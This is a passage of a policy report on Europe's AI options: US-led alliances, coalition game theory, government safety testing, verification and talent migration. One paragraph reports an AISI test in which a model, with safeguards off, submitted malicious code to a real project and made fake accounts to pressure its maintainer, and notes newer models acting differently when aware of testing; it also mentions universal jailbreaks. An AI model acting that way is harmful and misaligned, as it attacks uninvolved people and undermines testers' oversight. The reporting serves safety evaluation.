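The EU was not among the signatories. Its member states had authorised the Commission to negotiate only on 11 November and were still coordinating their positions, so the Commission had no authority to sign four days later, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese summary of Western press reports. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign later that week. It is unclear whether they did, but Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*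 still reported ten signatories on 24 November.

Member states objected to vague definitions, to the term "super intelligence" and to possible limits on their freedom to regulate (Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026)). The definitions are very broad. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that "sensitive technologies" include materials, components and knowledge that could give a hostile actor undue economic leverage. That could cover almost anything with few suppliers, including the Zeiss mirrors in ASML's machines. "Critical infrastructure" extends to ports, energy networks and digital platforms.

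The declaration does not create a common list of controlled goods or a binding export regime, so the United States could not use it to force the Dutch government to stop a sale. But US officials could remind the Dutch that they had agreed to protect such technologies together. Some member states therefore asked for objective criteria.

The dispute over the term "super intelligence" is also legal. The AI Act regulates artificial intelligence, and a second term with no agreed meaning could create doubt about what the EU had signed up to. A footnote in the final text explains that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence.

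A harder disagreement concerns one of the declaration's five proposed working groups, which would deal with "pro-innovation policy frameworks". The Trump administration dislikes European AI regulation and hopes to use Pax Silica to promote lighter rules. If the EU joined, it could have to defend the AI Act inside an American-led group while the Commission was deciding whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

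### The export programme and bilateral deals

Pax Silica is meant to coordinate governments. The United States also has the American AI Exports Program to sell American products, which President Trump set up by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data centres and cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The Commerce Department selects packages together with other agencies, and the winners can get government help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, said the wider aim was to "ensure American-led systems are the global default".

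A package suits a country that has few engineers and wants working AI services soon. It suits the EU less well because European governments can usually borrow without American help, and a buyer that takes every layer from one group of suppliers will find it harder to replace any of them. A country could reduce this risk by owning the machines and insisting on the right to run other models on them.

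The United States also makes separate deals with individual countries. In May 2025 it reached a preliminary understanding with the United Arab Emirates that reportedly allowed the country to import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000, about a third of its share for one year. The Emirates did get chips, but they had to invest heavily in the United States and accept strict security conditions, and each new shipment still requires a licence.

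Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in September 2025, covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. By December Washington had suspended it over trade disputes, including one about Britain's digital services tax. Japan and South Korea signed similar deals in October 2025. All three are memoranda rather than treaties, so the US government can suspend them without asking Congress.

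Europe has reasonable grounds for aligning with Washington. It cannot make the chips it needs, and The Next Web summarises supporters' view that shaping the rules from inside is the realistic form of sovereignty. Joining Pax Silica also committed the EU to little, since the text is not binding, and staying out would have left Washington to deal with member states one at a time. The main problem is that alignment helps secure supply only while relations are good, and a cut-off is most likely when they are bad. Signing therefore seems defensible as diplomacy, but governments should not cut spending on fallback models and chips because of it.

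### China's alternative

China wants to lead its own grouping. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. China presents the organization as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with poorer countries. It objects to Pax Silica, arguing that AI belongs to all of humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs around it. Science and Technology Daily adds that separating supply chains would raise costs and deprive companies of markets.

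Relying on the United States has real drawbacks, but China also restricts exports when it suits its interests, as it has done with rare earths. The Chinese offer of membership can be attractive to a poor country, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and nearly free. An EU government would gain less because it can download those models without becoming a member. Membership might give it some influence over Chinese developers, but it could easily lose American goodwill, on which its supply of chips depends.

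Many countries would rather not choose sides. Science and Technology Daily cites a CSIS report from September that found middle powers "joining everything". This hedging works as long as neither side demands exclusivity. The Pax Silica Declaration does not require it, but in August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about exclusivity. Although the draft is not binding, if Washington made access conditional on staying out of other projects, a country could no longer accept an American offer and remain in a coalition with its neighbours.

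### Partnerships among middle powers

Canada and Germany have gone furthest in presenting their cooperation as an alternative to dependence. In February 2026 they launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, with a joint declaration of intent on AI covering computing infrastructure, research and skilled staff. Canada has energy, AI researchers and its own AI developer, Cohere, which complement Germany's industrial customers and data. But the declaration does not oblige either country to spend anything, and the alliance will have little effect until one of them buys from the other's companies.

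The EU has digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Canada, which consist mostly of regular meetings and joint research. They are useful for agreeing on standards but would not help much in a cut-off. The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, is a stronger arrangement. Canada joined part of it in 2024 and South Korea in 2025. Both pay into its budget, so their researchers can compete for grants on the same terms as Europeans.

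Brookings wants AI coalitions to grant access in return for contributions, so that only countries that contribute to a shared cluster or model can use it. Members would find it difficult to agree on the value of each contribution when one brings money, another electricity and a third factory data. If the rules counted only money, Canada would have little reason to offer its power supply and Japan little reason to offer its data.

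Together, these countries have a large market, most of the world's advanced memory chips and the machines that print processors, so they could negotiate better terms as a group than any of them could alone. But the coalition would contain no frontier developer and no maker of leading AI processors, and Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. When the EU hesitated over the San Francisco Declaration, which has no legal force, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom signed it anyway. Governments that want middle powers to take a common position have not yet achieved one, even on a non-binding text.

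Canada's position differs because it is outside Pax Silica and has no membership to lose. It also sends roughly three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so Washington could put pressure on it without using AI.

### Why members defect

A coalition can fall apart even if all its members benefit. Suppose five countries share a hypothetical AI project and each pays $10 billion a year. Each country's contribution gives all five $4 billion in benefits, whether or not they pay. Washington offers any country that leaves a separate deal worth $3 billion a year. If the others keep paying, a country that leaves saves $10 billion, loses $4 billion in benefits and gains $3 billion from the deal, so it is $9 billion a year better off.

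| One country's net gain per year ($ billion) | The other four stay | The other four leave |
|---|---|---|
| It stays and pays | 20 − 10 = 10 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| It leaves and takes the American offer | 16 + 3 = 19 | 3 |

Each country does better by leaving, whatever the others do, but if all five leave, each ends up with 3 instead of 10. The American offer makes this problem worse but does not cause it, because a country that stopped paying and took no offer would still gain 16 from the others' work by free-riding.

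Members can change the result by changing the rules. The next table gives the American offer needed to tempt one country away if the other four stay.

| Rules of the project | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving | Offer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits | 10 | 16 + offer | None |
| Only contributors benefit | 10 | offer | More than 10 |
| Only contributors benefit, and they pay in advance | 10 | offer − 10 | More than 20 |
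| The same, plus procurement worth 5 to each member | 15 | offer − 10 | More than 25 |

Restricting the benefits to contributors, as Brookings proposes, makes the largest difference because it stops free-riding. It works for computing time or a closed model, but not for open weights or for the lower prices that American suppliers might offer once they had a competitor. If half the benefit reached outsiders anyway, an offer of just over $2 billion would be enough. Even with restricted access, a country that expects the others to leave would still lose 6 by staying, so somebody has to commit first.

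*Sunk contributions*, which members pay in advance and cannot get back, help with that. Leaving then saves a member no money, and the project can continue on what the country has already paid. Leicht's plan for a frontier developer relies on this. But advance payment alone is not enough to keep members in. If outsiders could still use the results, a country that had already paid would get 20 − 10 + 3 = 13 by taking the American offer and 10 by staying. Advance payment also makes governments slower to join, because each would prefer to see whether the others pay first. And since frontier models lose their value quickly, the project would soon need more money, and each request would give members another chance to leave.

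Supermajority voting makes it harder for Washington to pay a member to stay and obstruct. If decisions had to be unanimous, an offer of slightly more than $10 billion to one country could block a project worth $50 billion a year to all five together. If four votes out of five were enough, Washington would have to win over two countries. The EU's qualified majority normally requires 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population, and at least four countries are needed to block a proposal. But a vote cannot force an outvoted government to connect a data centre to its grid or withhold an export licence. Washington could also persuade a supermajority to accept American terms against the wishes of the rest.

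Reciprocal procurement gives each member customers that it would lose by leaving. Companies and workers who depend on those customers will also lobby their government to stay, and their support may outlast a minister's. But orders go to countries with something to sell, so Germany and Japan could do well while a member with few technology companies would mostly be paying for other countries' products. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement is also a legal obstacle. The EU, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the United Kingdom all belong to it, and it generally forbids parties to discriminate against one another's suppliers in the contracts it covers. Its security exception might cover a power grid but is unlikely to cover a ministry's translation software.

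These calculations assume that Washington makes a modest offer. It could also make threats, such as tariffs or delayed chip licences, which would have the same effect as a larger offer. For a country that depends on American troops, a rule about computing time is unlikely to outweigh such threats. A coalition would be more stable if it started with projects that Washington does not mind, such as industrial AI or shared reserves of open-weight models, and let members keep their American agreements as long as Washington allows it.

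## Influencing the safety of models built elsewhere

An alliance may give a bloc access to a model, but it does not make the model safe. Although Europeans could not use Fable 5 during the June suspension, an attacker with a stolen copy could still have used it against them. A bloc without a frontier developer therefore has reason to care how American and Chinese companies build and test their models, including models it never buys.

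### Safety as a public good

Safety work is often what economists call a *public good*, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who did not pay. If British testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it, users in Brazil gain as much as users in Britain, so every government is tempted to let another one pay.

Suppose a safety measure costs C and reduces the expected damage worldwide by B. A country that would suffer a share s of the damage gains s × B, so paying for the measure alone makes sense only if B is more than C/s. If each country's share of the damage roughly matches its share of world economic output, the thresholds are as follows.

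| Who pays | Share of world output | Damage a dollar must prevent worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.4% | $29 |
| EU | 18% | $5.60 |
| United States | 26% | $3.80 |
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together | 30% | $3.30 |

The world as a whole gains from any measure that prevents more than a dollar of damage per dollar spent, but governments acting alone will neglect many of these measures. The six middle powers in the last row have slightly more reason to pay than the United States does, but only if they act together.

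Some measures are cheap enough for one country to fund alone. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a budget of £66 million a year. The cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that year cost the British economy about £1.9 billion, by one estimate. If AISI lowered the yearly chance of one such attack in Britain by 3.5 percentage points, the expected savings would cover its budget, even without counting benefits abroad.

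Free-riding also does less harm in safety research than in a joint model project. A bloc that pays for safety research wants American developers to use the results for free, because their models are the ones it worries about.

### What government testers get and find

AISI tests models from the leading developers, often before release. No British law requires the companies to cooperate, but they voluntarily give testers access, sometimes with a model's safeguards switched off. The testers report flaws to the developer, which decides what to fix. AISI cannot delay a release and does not certify models as safe. Access was slow at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the large labs had not yet provided the early access they had agreed to at a summit the previous November.

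AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that defeats a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. But the safeguards were improving. Experts took about 40 times as long to break one model's protections against biological misuse as to break those of a model released six months earlier. Developers act on at least some of these findings. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that British and American government testers had found a jailbreak so serious that it redesigned part of its safeguards.

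In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI describes a test that went wrong. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Schwab and colleagues count nineteen such unsanctioned actions across ten of AISI's test runs.

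When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also mentioned being in a test more often, so some of the improvement may disappear outside testing. The episode also shows that a government tester can cause the kind of accident its work is meant to prevent.

Britain has built up expertise in testing models for safety, but its access to them depends on the companies and on Washington. The June order covered all foreign persons, which on its face included British officials doing this testing. Other countries' testers are no stronger. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied has no power to act on its results.

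### Shared tests and incident reports

In 2024, the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore and several other governments linked their testing bodies in what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members can divide the testing and look for problems that an American developer might overlook. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, they put more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and found the safeguards somewhat weaker outside English.

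Anyone can run such tests on open weights without asking permission. Closed frontier models are harder to test, because a developer that trusts AISI with an unreleased model may not want to share it with ten governments. Members can still share methods. Under the Cabinet Office's non-binding *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AISI and its Norwegian counterpart will exchange testing practices and knowledge of what advanced systems can do.

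Sharing accident reports costs less than testing and could warn other governments before a failure happens again. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, although more press attention would also raise the count. But Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of Californian and European reporting rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Governments could therefore fail to hear about the accidents that best predict a serious one, such as when a model breaks out of a test but happens to do no damage.

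### Research and verification

Safety research is the easiest contribution for an outsider to make because it needs nobody's consent. In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for work on keeping AI systems under human control. It shared the cost with partners including Canada's safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic. Developers will probably adopt a cheap technique that makes their models more reliable, but they have much less reason to adopt one that delays a release or makes a model less capable, and more research does not change that.

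Limits on AI development would also need *verification*, a way for rivals to check that each is keeping its promises. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a method in which an inspector sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector learns whether a chip is in use but nothing about its work, which should make the check more acceptable to a government that fears spying.

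Inspectors may need to check only a small number of chips. If an operator declared its chips idle but secretly used 1% of them, checking 300 at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of exposing it, however large the data centre was. But inspectors can only sample declared chips, so Belfield also proposes a registry in which every advanced chip has its own number, with records of each sale and random audits.

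Under one plan, the network of testing bodies would gradually become an international agency. Its members would first test models together, then agree on safeguards, and only later inspect data centres. States without certified rules on frontier AI could not import advanced chips. This would give most countries a strong reason to join, but not the two that matter most, because the United States designs the chips and China already cannot buy the best ones. The plan also depends on progress continuing to require huge amounts of compute. If developers learned to train dangerous models on small or scattered clusters, inspectors would have much less to look for.

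A middle power could help make verification acceptable to both the United States and China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips contained tracking features or a remote off switch. Beijing would presumably be just as suspicious of inspection equipment designed in the United States. European or Singaporean researchers could develop and openly test an alternative, and the EU's gigafactories would be a good place to try it at scale. Chip-makers would still have to cooperate if the method needed changes to the chips.

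### Proposals to limit superintelligence

Some campaigners want to stop companies from building *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds humans at almost all intellectual work. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of a moratorium on training above a set amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also forbid research that brings superintelligence materially closer. Only members could own or run chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision, and members would have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. The plan relies on the United States and China to lead it.

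In *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), Amadori, Alfour and co-authors argue that if the superpowers do not cooperate, they will race for AI that gives them an overwhelming military advantage. One superpower may come to dominate the world, one that is about to lose may start a war, or both may lose control of the technology. A middle power can neither win this race nor stop it alone. Its safety depends on a superpower winning without a war, keeping control of its AI and then choosing to respect the middle power's sovereignty.

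Their second paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes a coalition that starts without the superpowers. Members would ban dangerous AI research at home and let other members verify their compliance. They would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with countries outside the coalition, increase sanctions as those countries came closer to superintelligence, and promise to defend one another. Each new member would add to the disadvantages of staying outside, until the United States and China preferred to join.

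The last step is the weakest. According to the first paper, the superpowers race because they expect the winner to dominate the world, so the coalition would have to threaten a loss larger than that prize. Withholding ASML's machines, one of its best means of pressure, would hurt chip production only after some years, and by then the race might be over. Refusing American AI services would be quicker, but members would be cutting themselves off. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a year without American models could cost the EU up to $120 billion. Most of the likely members also rely on the United States for their defence, so a promise to defend one another against it would be hard to believe.

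The proposal looks more realistic if the superpowers come to fear the technology itself. Emily Otto, a contributor to *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), thinks either superpower would frantically try to stop an AI that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction. A coalition with a tested agreement and working inspections could then be very useful, though more by supplying a plan than by applying pressure.

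Governments have made little progress towards even a narrower agreement. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). With less than a month left, no such agreement appears close.

### Von der Leyen's pledge and the Trump–Xi summit

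*State of the Union 2026* (European Commission, 2026) records two promises about frontier safety that von der Leyen made in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026. She would bring the main frontier labs together to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", and the EU would keep working with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she named Canada and the United Kingdom as partners. She also said that Europe could get the most value from frontier technology without developing it.

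The phrase "pace the frontier" came from Dario Amodei, who had called for a slowdown a few days earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei wanted outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied his rhetoric "almost wholesale". Amodei also wants tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. These measures could weaken Chinese open models, Europe's main fallback.

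Five days after the speech, von der Leyen joined the leaders and ministers who called for mandatory testing. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. Eight EU governments signed, including Germany's. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day, according to Stanciuc. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, nevertheless wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency.

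Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Kevin Allison, another contributor to Lewis and colleagues, had expected at best "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks". In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed on an "incident line" for AI emergencies but not on any slowdown. Europe had no part in the talks. Unless the two governments share what they tell each other over the line, other countries may not learn of an emergency until it affects them.

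The Commission does not seem to have held its meeting with the labs by early December, but France held one. About 50 people, including heads of government and leaders of major labs, took part in Emmanuel Macron's talks in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The talks led to the Paris Call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as the first to sign. Google, Meta and xAI were not among these first signatories.

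The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of test methods and results. They also accepted independent evaluation overseen by national authorities. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms too, but that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth.

Four days later EU leaders met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns of AI's dangers, was due to brief them alongside Mistral's chief executive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* that the agenda put competitiveness first.

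### Whether outsiders can influence the leaders

Chatham House doubts that governments can coordinate meaningfully on AI at present. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, it argues that private companies hold the data on what their models can do, rivalry between the great powers rules out binding promises, and international institutions cannot enforce anything. It argues that coordination becomes possible only after a cross-border crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. García Herrero similarly writes that "rules without leverage are not governance", and Leicht thinks that no international agreement can bind Washington.

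Events in the autumn of 2026 mostly support them. European leaders made speeches and signed declarations, and the two governments that could slow the race decided not to. Bringing people together has also achieved less than the guest lists suggest. Chan (2026) reports in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were due at a G7 lunch in France on 17 June. Europe remained cut off from Fable 5 for another two weeks after that date.

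Technical competence has a better record of influencing developers. Government testers had no power to order Anthropic to redesign a safeguard, but the company did so because they had found a problem it had missed. This influence works when a developer wants to fix the problem. It would not persuade a company to give up a profitable model, so it cannot replace the binding limits that the sceptics consider impossible.

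If Chatham House is right that governments will act only after a crisis, and only through institutions that already exist, then testing bodies, reporting channels and inspection methods must be in place beforehand, which is a reason to start building them now. The middle powers can do much of this without the superpowers' agreement, and it would cost very little compared with a frontier model or even a single gigafactory.

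The EU and Britain could begin by combining the Commission's legal powers with AISI's experienced testers. The Commission has few safety staff, and AISI has no power to demand a model. The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and it could seek some of them from AISI. These experts would still have no right to test the models that American labs keep for their own use.

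## How talent outflow changes each option

Every option open to a non-leading bloc depends on a fairly small number of people. The Commission needs evaluators who can find flaws a developer missed, a gigafactory needs customers who can use tens of thousands of chips at once, and a frontier project needs researchers who have already built a frontier model. Europe trains many of these people but has long lost some of them to the United States. Recent data suggest that the total flow across the Atlantic is now close to balanced, but they include little information about the few people who would be hardest to replace.

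### What the migration data count

The three main datasets define AI talent differently. Stanford HAI uses one from Zeki, a company that tracks people outside China who have produced AI research, datasets or models. It also uses LinkedIn data, which depend on how members describe their jobs and skills. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the Berlin think tank Interface, uses public professional profiles collected by Revelio Labs. It finds 1.6 million AI professionals and sorts them into three tiers. The top tier consists of researchers and engineers who work directly with deep learning, the method behind today's leading models.

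| Data | Whom they count | Latest result for Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Zeki | Authors and inventors with visible AI work | Net loss of 2.4 people (12-month average), 2025 |
| LinkedIn | Members with AI skills or jobs on their profiles | Net gain of 0.17 per 10,000 members, 2025 |
| Interface, top tier | People whose profiles show deep-learning work | 65% more people than a year earlier |

A 65% increase in a year is hard to believe, even though a country can lose a few people to migration and still have more experts if its universities train enough new ones. Science|Business (2026), which reported the national growth rates, warns that some of the changes may come from the method. Interface used a language model to sort the profiles, and the model's choices matched human judgement in 80 of 100 test cases. Germany has about 75,000 people in the middle tier, for software and data professionals,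 and 17,000 in the top one. If 9% of the middle tier had moved up because they described their jobs differently, that would account for the whole increase.

The same problem affects the most alarming figure, a 45% fall in France's top tier. Zeki's data show French net migration of about zero in 2025, and BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) found that France had kept its position in attracting skilled workers. France issued 16% fewer long-term visas to salaried workers that year, so it has probably become less attractive, but it is unlikely to have lost nearly half its AI researchers.

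Data from sites like LinkedIn are fairly good evidence of where people work, since few have a reason to lie about it, but much weaker evidence of what they can do. The State of AI makes this point about a count by the property company CBRE, which found 751,000 workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada in June 2026, up 45% in a year. The count relies on what members put on their profiles, and in a boom many people add AI to theirs. BCG counts anyone who lists at least one of a set of skills that includes Hadoop, an older program for processing large datasets, so a data analyst in a bank counts as much as the designer of a frontier model.

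The datasets agree better about the United States. In Zeki's data, the country's net gain fell from a peak of 324.6 people in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These are probably monthly averages, which would put the full-year gain for 2025 at about 310 people and Germany's loss at about 30, out of 48,520. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* summarises the trend as an 89% drop since 2017 in researchers and developers moving to the United States, with an 80% drop in the last year. But the chapter charts net flow, so some of the decline may come from people leaving. BCG found that 12% fewer AI workers moved between countries in 2025 than in 2024, and that AI was the one skilled category in which the United States did not extend its lead.

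Interface's *Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from?* (2024) found that European countries were "losing significant AI talent" to the United States, as quoted by Euronews (2026). Interface now finds more people moving from the United States to Europe than the other way. Science|Business adds that the margin is very small and results mainly from a steep fall in moves to the United States, and that the figures cover technology workers in general. Euronews also cites estimates by the investment firm Atomico that Europe gained 26,000 technology workers overall in 2024, half as many as in 2022, despite losing people to the United States, Canada and Australia.

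### Students, senior researchers, founders and companies

European countries seem to be keeping more of the students they train. The share of Germany's AI workforce with a first degree from a German university rose from 46% to 49.8% between 2024 and 2025, and Finland's domestic share rose from 50% to 59%. Interface attributes this to investment in education, but the share would also rise if fewer foreigners came. The Netherlands keeps about twice as many of its international graduates as the European average.

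Senior researchers are harder to track. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes Europeans who work in California, so it indicates how much talent a coalition might recruit, not how much it has.

Data on individual companies show more clearly which ones are winning the competition for senior staff. In the spring of 2023, Google DeepMind, which is based in London, hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring two, according to Zeki figures in Fortune (2026). Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1 and OpenAI's was 5.7 to 1. DeepMind is still growing, and its figures cover offices worldwide. Britain also keeps the researchers who leave DeepMind for London start-ups.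 But Anthropic's ratio suggests that people who join the leading American companies rarely leave, so hiring them back would probably be hard.

Migration statistics count a departing founder as one person, but the founder also takes away future jobs. *The Silicon vs. Scale Map* (Ghauri, 2026) describes Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who spent 13 years building a software company and then created OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. For a few weeks, people cited OpenClaw as proof that Europeans could build agents without the large companies. In February 2026, Steinberger joined OpenAI and moved to San Francisco.

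A company can move abroad while its staff stay. CFG's *AI Preparedness* reports that about 30% of European unicorns (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021. Many presumably kept engineers in Europe, but decisions, stock-market listings and later investment tend to follow the headquarters. When Google bought DeepMind, the researchers stayed in London, so migration data would show no loss even though an American company had taken control.

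### Why people leave

High American pay is the most obvious cause of the outflow. Leicht puts the going rate for senior researchers at Meta at $5–8 million a year. Much of the pay at leading labs comes as shares, which European employers struggle to match because their own shares are less likely to become very valuable. BCG notes that skilled workers kept arriving in the United States in 2025 despite stricter immigration policy, and concludes that pay, opportunity and the strength of the industry still outweigh visa problems. BCG inferred this from the numbers without asking people why they moved, and the conclusion applies better to skilled workers in general than to AI workers.

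Access to compute probably matters too. University researchers often cannot get the machines that corporate labs use every day. But the companies with the most chips also pay the most, so migration data cannot separate the effect of compute from that of pay.

The strongest evidence about founders concerns access to capital. CFG reports that European companies received 6% of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups in 2023. EU pension funds put 0.018% of their assets into venture capital, compared with 1.9% for American ones, and they have far less to invest overall. A start-up that needs hundreds of millions of euros therefore often has to look for American investors, who may prefer an American company.

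Skilled people also like to work near one another. San Francisco has 3.3 top-tier AI professionals per 1,000 inhabitants and Amsterdam has 2.5, yet Amsterdam has no frontier developer, and Dutch venture investment is below the European average. Having many experts in one city does not seem to be enough to produce a frontier developer without funding and compute.

Visa rules clearly affect students. Arrivals of Indian students in the United States fell by 46% in a year and Chinese arrivals by 26%, while American pay remained high. Interface links this to cuts in science funding as well as stricter entry rules. The Trump administration's $100,000 fee on H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers, came too late to explain the shift because it was announced in September 2025, the month Interface's data end. Science|Business also mentions layoffs at technology companies and worries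 about safety and quality of life.

Of the possible causes of outflow, AI regulation has the least support in the data. The transatlantic talent balance moved in Europe's favour while the AI Act was coming into force. The Act also applies equally in Germany and France, so it cannot explain any difference between them. Regulation may still influence where founders start companies, but differences among 27 national systems of company law, health data and public procurement probably hinder them more than the Act's duties on frontier models do.

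### A simple model of the talent stock

A bloc's number of AI experts changes from year to year as follows:

next year's stock = current stock × (1 − outflow rate) + new entrants + returners

The stock of experts stops changing when arrivals equal departures, so it settles at the number of annual arrivals divided by the annual outflow rate. Suppose, for illustration, that new entrants and returners total 700 people a year. If 8% of experts leave each year, the stock settles at 700 ÷ 0.08 = 8,750. If 6% leave, it settles at about 11,700, a third more. To reach the same size with an outflow of 8%, the bloc would need about 933 arrivals a year.

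Reducing the outflow takes a long time to have its full effect. The next table compares it with a one-time campaign that recruits 1,000 extra people while the outflow stays at 8%.

| Time since the change | Outflow falls to 6% | 1,000 extra recruits, once |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 8,750 | 9,750 |
| 5 years | 9,530 | 9,410 |
| 10 years | 10,100 | 9,180 |
| Eventually | 11,700 | 8,750 |

The recruitment campaign is better for the first few years, which may be the ones that matter in AI. But its effect fades unless the bloc also gives the recruits reasons to stay.

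The model gives everyone equal weight, so it understates the loss of a few senior people. Suppose 50 of the 8,750 know how to lead a large training run. If 20 of them leave, the stock falls by 0.2%, but the bloc loses 40% of the people who could run a frontier project. It also loses the training they would have given younger colleagues, some of whom may follow them. National averages could therefore improve while a bloc became less able to build an advanced model.

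### What the losses do to each option

The talent shortage already affects regulators. CFG reports that the EU's AI Office had to hire mostly junior employees because of slow procedures and limits on pay, while Britain's AISI recruited former OpenAI and DeepMind staff within months. AISI has advertised packages of up to about £145,000, which is high for a civil servant but a small fraction of what a leading lab pays. AISI's speed and access to unreleased models must also have attracted people, and the AI Office could copy at least the speed.

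A junior evaluator can check whether a developer has filed the right documents, but judging whether the developer's tests would have caught a dangerous capability takes someone who has built or attacked such models. The AI Office has only 38 people working on AI safety, so losing five good ones would be serious. Their most likely next employers are the companies the Office supervises. CFG recommends paying close to industry rates and skipping the usual months of recruitment. It admits that hiring from regulated companies creates conflicts of interest and that security clearances can take 6 to 18 months.

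Europe risks building large data centres and having few teams able to use them. American tenants would then take more of the space. But data centres can also help keep people. If a gigafactory reserved chips for university groups, researchers who care more about their experiments than their salary would have one less reason to leave.

Talent outflow would hurt a joint frontier project most, because the project would have to hire people away from the American labs. Leicht budgets $65 billion for staff.

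| Group | People | Budget over four years | Pay per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | About 7 | $2.5 billion | About $360 million in total |
| Senior researchers | About 150 | $10 billion | $5–8 million a year |
| Technical staff | About 3,000 | $40 billion | About $3.3 million a year |
| Compensation for shares lost by leaving a lab | All of the above | At least $10 billion | About $3 million, once |

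The project's ordinary technical staff would earn several times as much as any European head of government, and voters would notice. The project would have to pay them in cash because it could not offer shares that might multiply in value. Even so, Leicht thinks former lab employees are essential because they bring methods that their old employers never published, which he calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage".

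The European Future AI Initiative has a far smaller budget than this. If it spread €1 billion over five years and spent all of it on technical staff at Leicht's rates, it could employ about 70 people and would have nothing left for computing hardware. It will have to recruit researchers who accept much lower pay in return for freedom or a public purpose, and there are probably too few of them to build a frontier model. A fast follower needs fewer such researchers and can learn from published work, but it will keep losing its best staff if the leaders offer them ten times as much.

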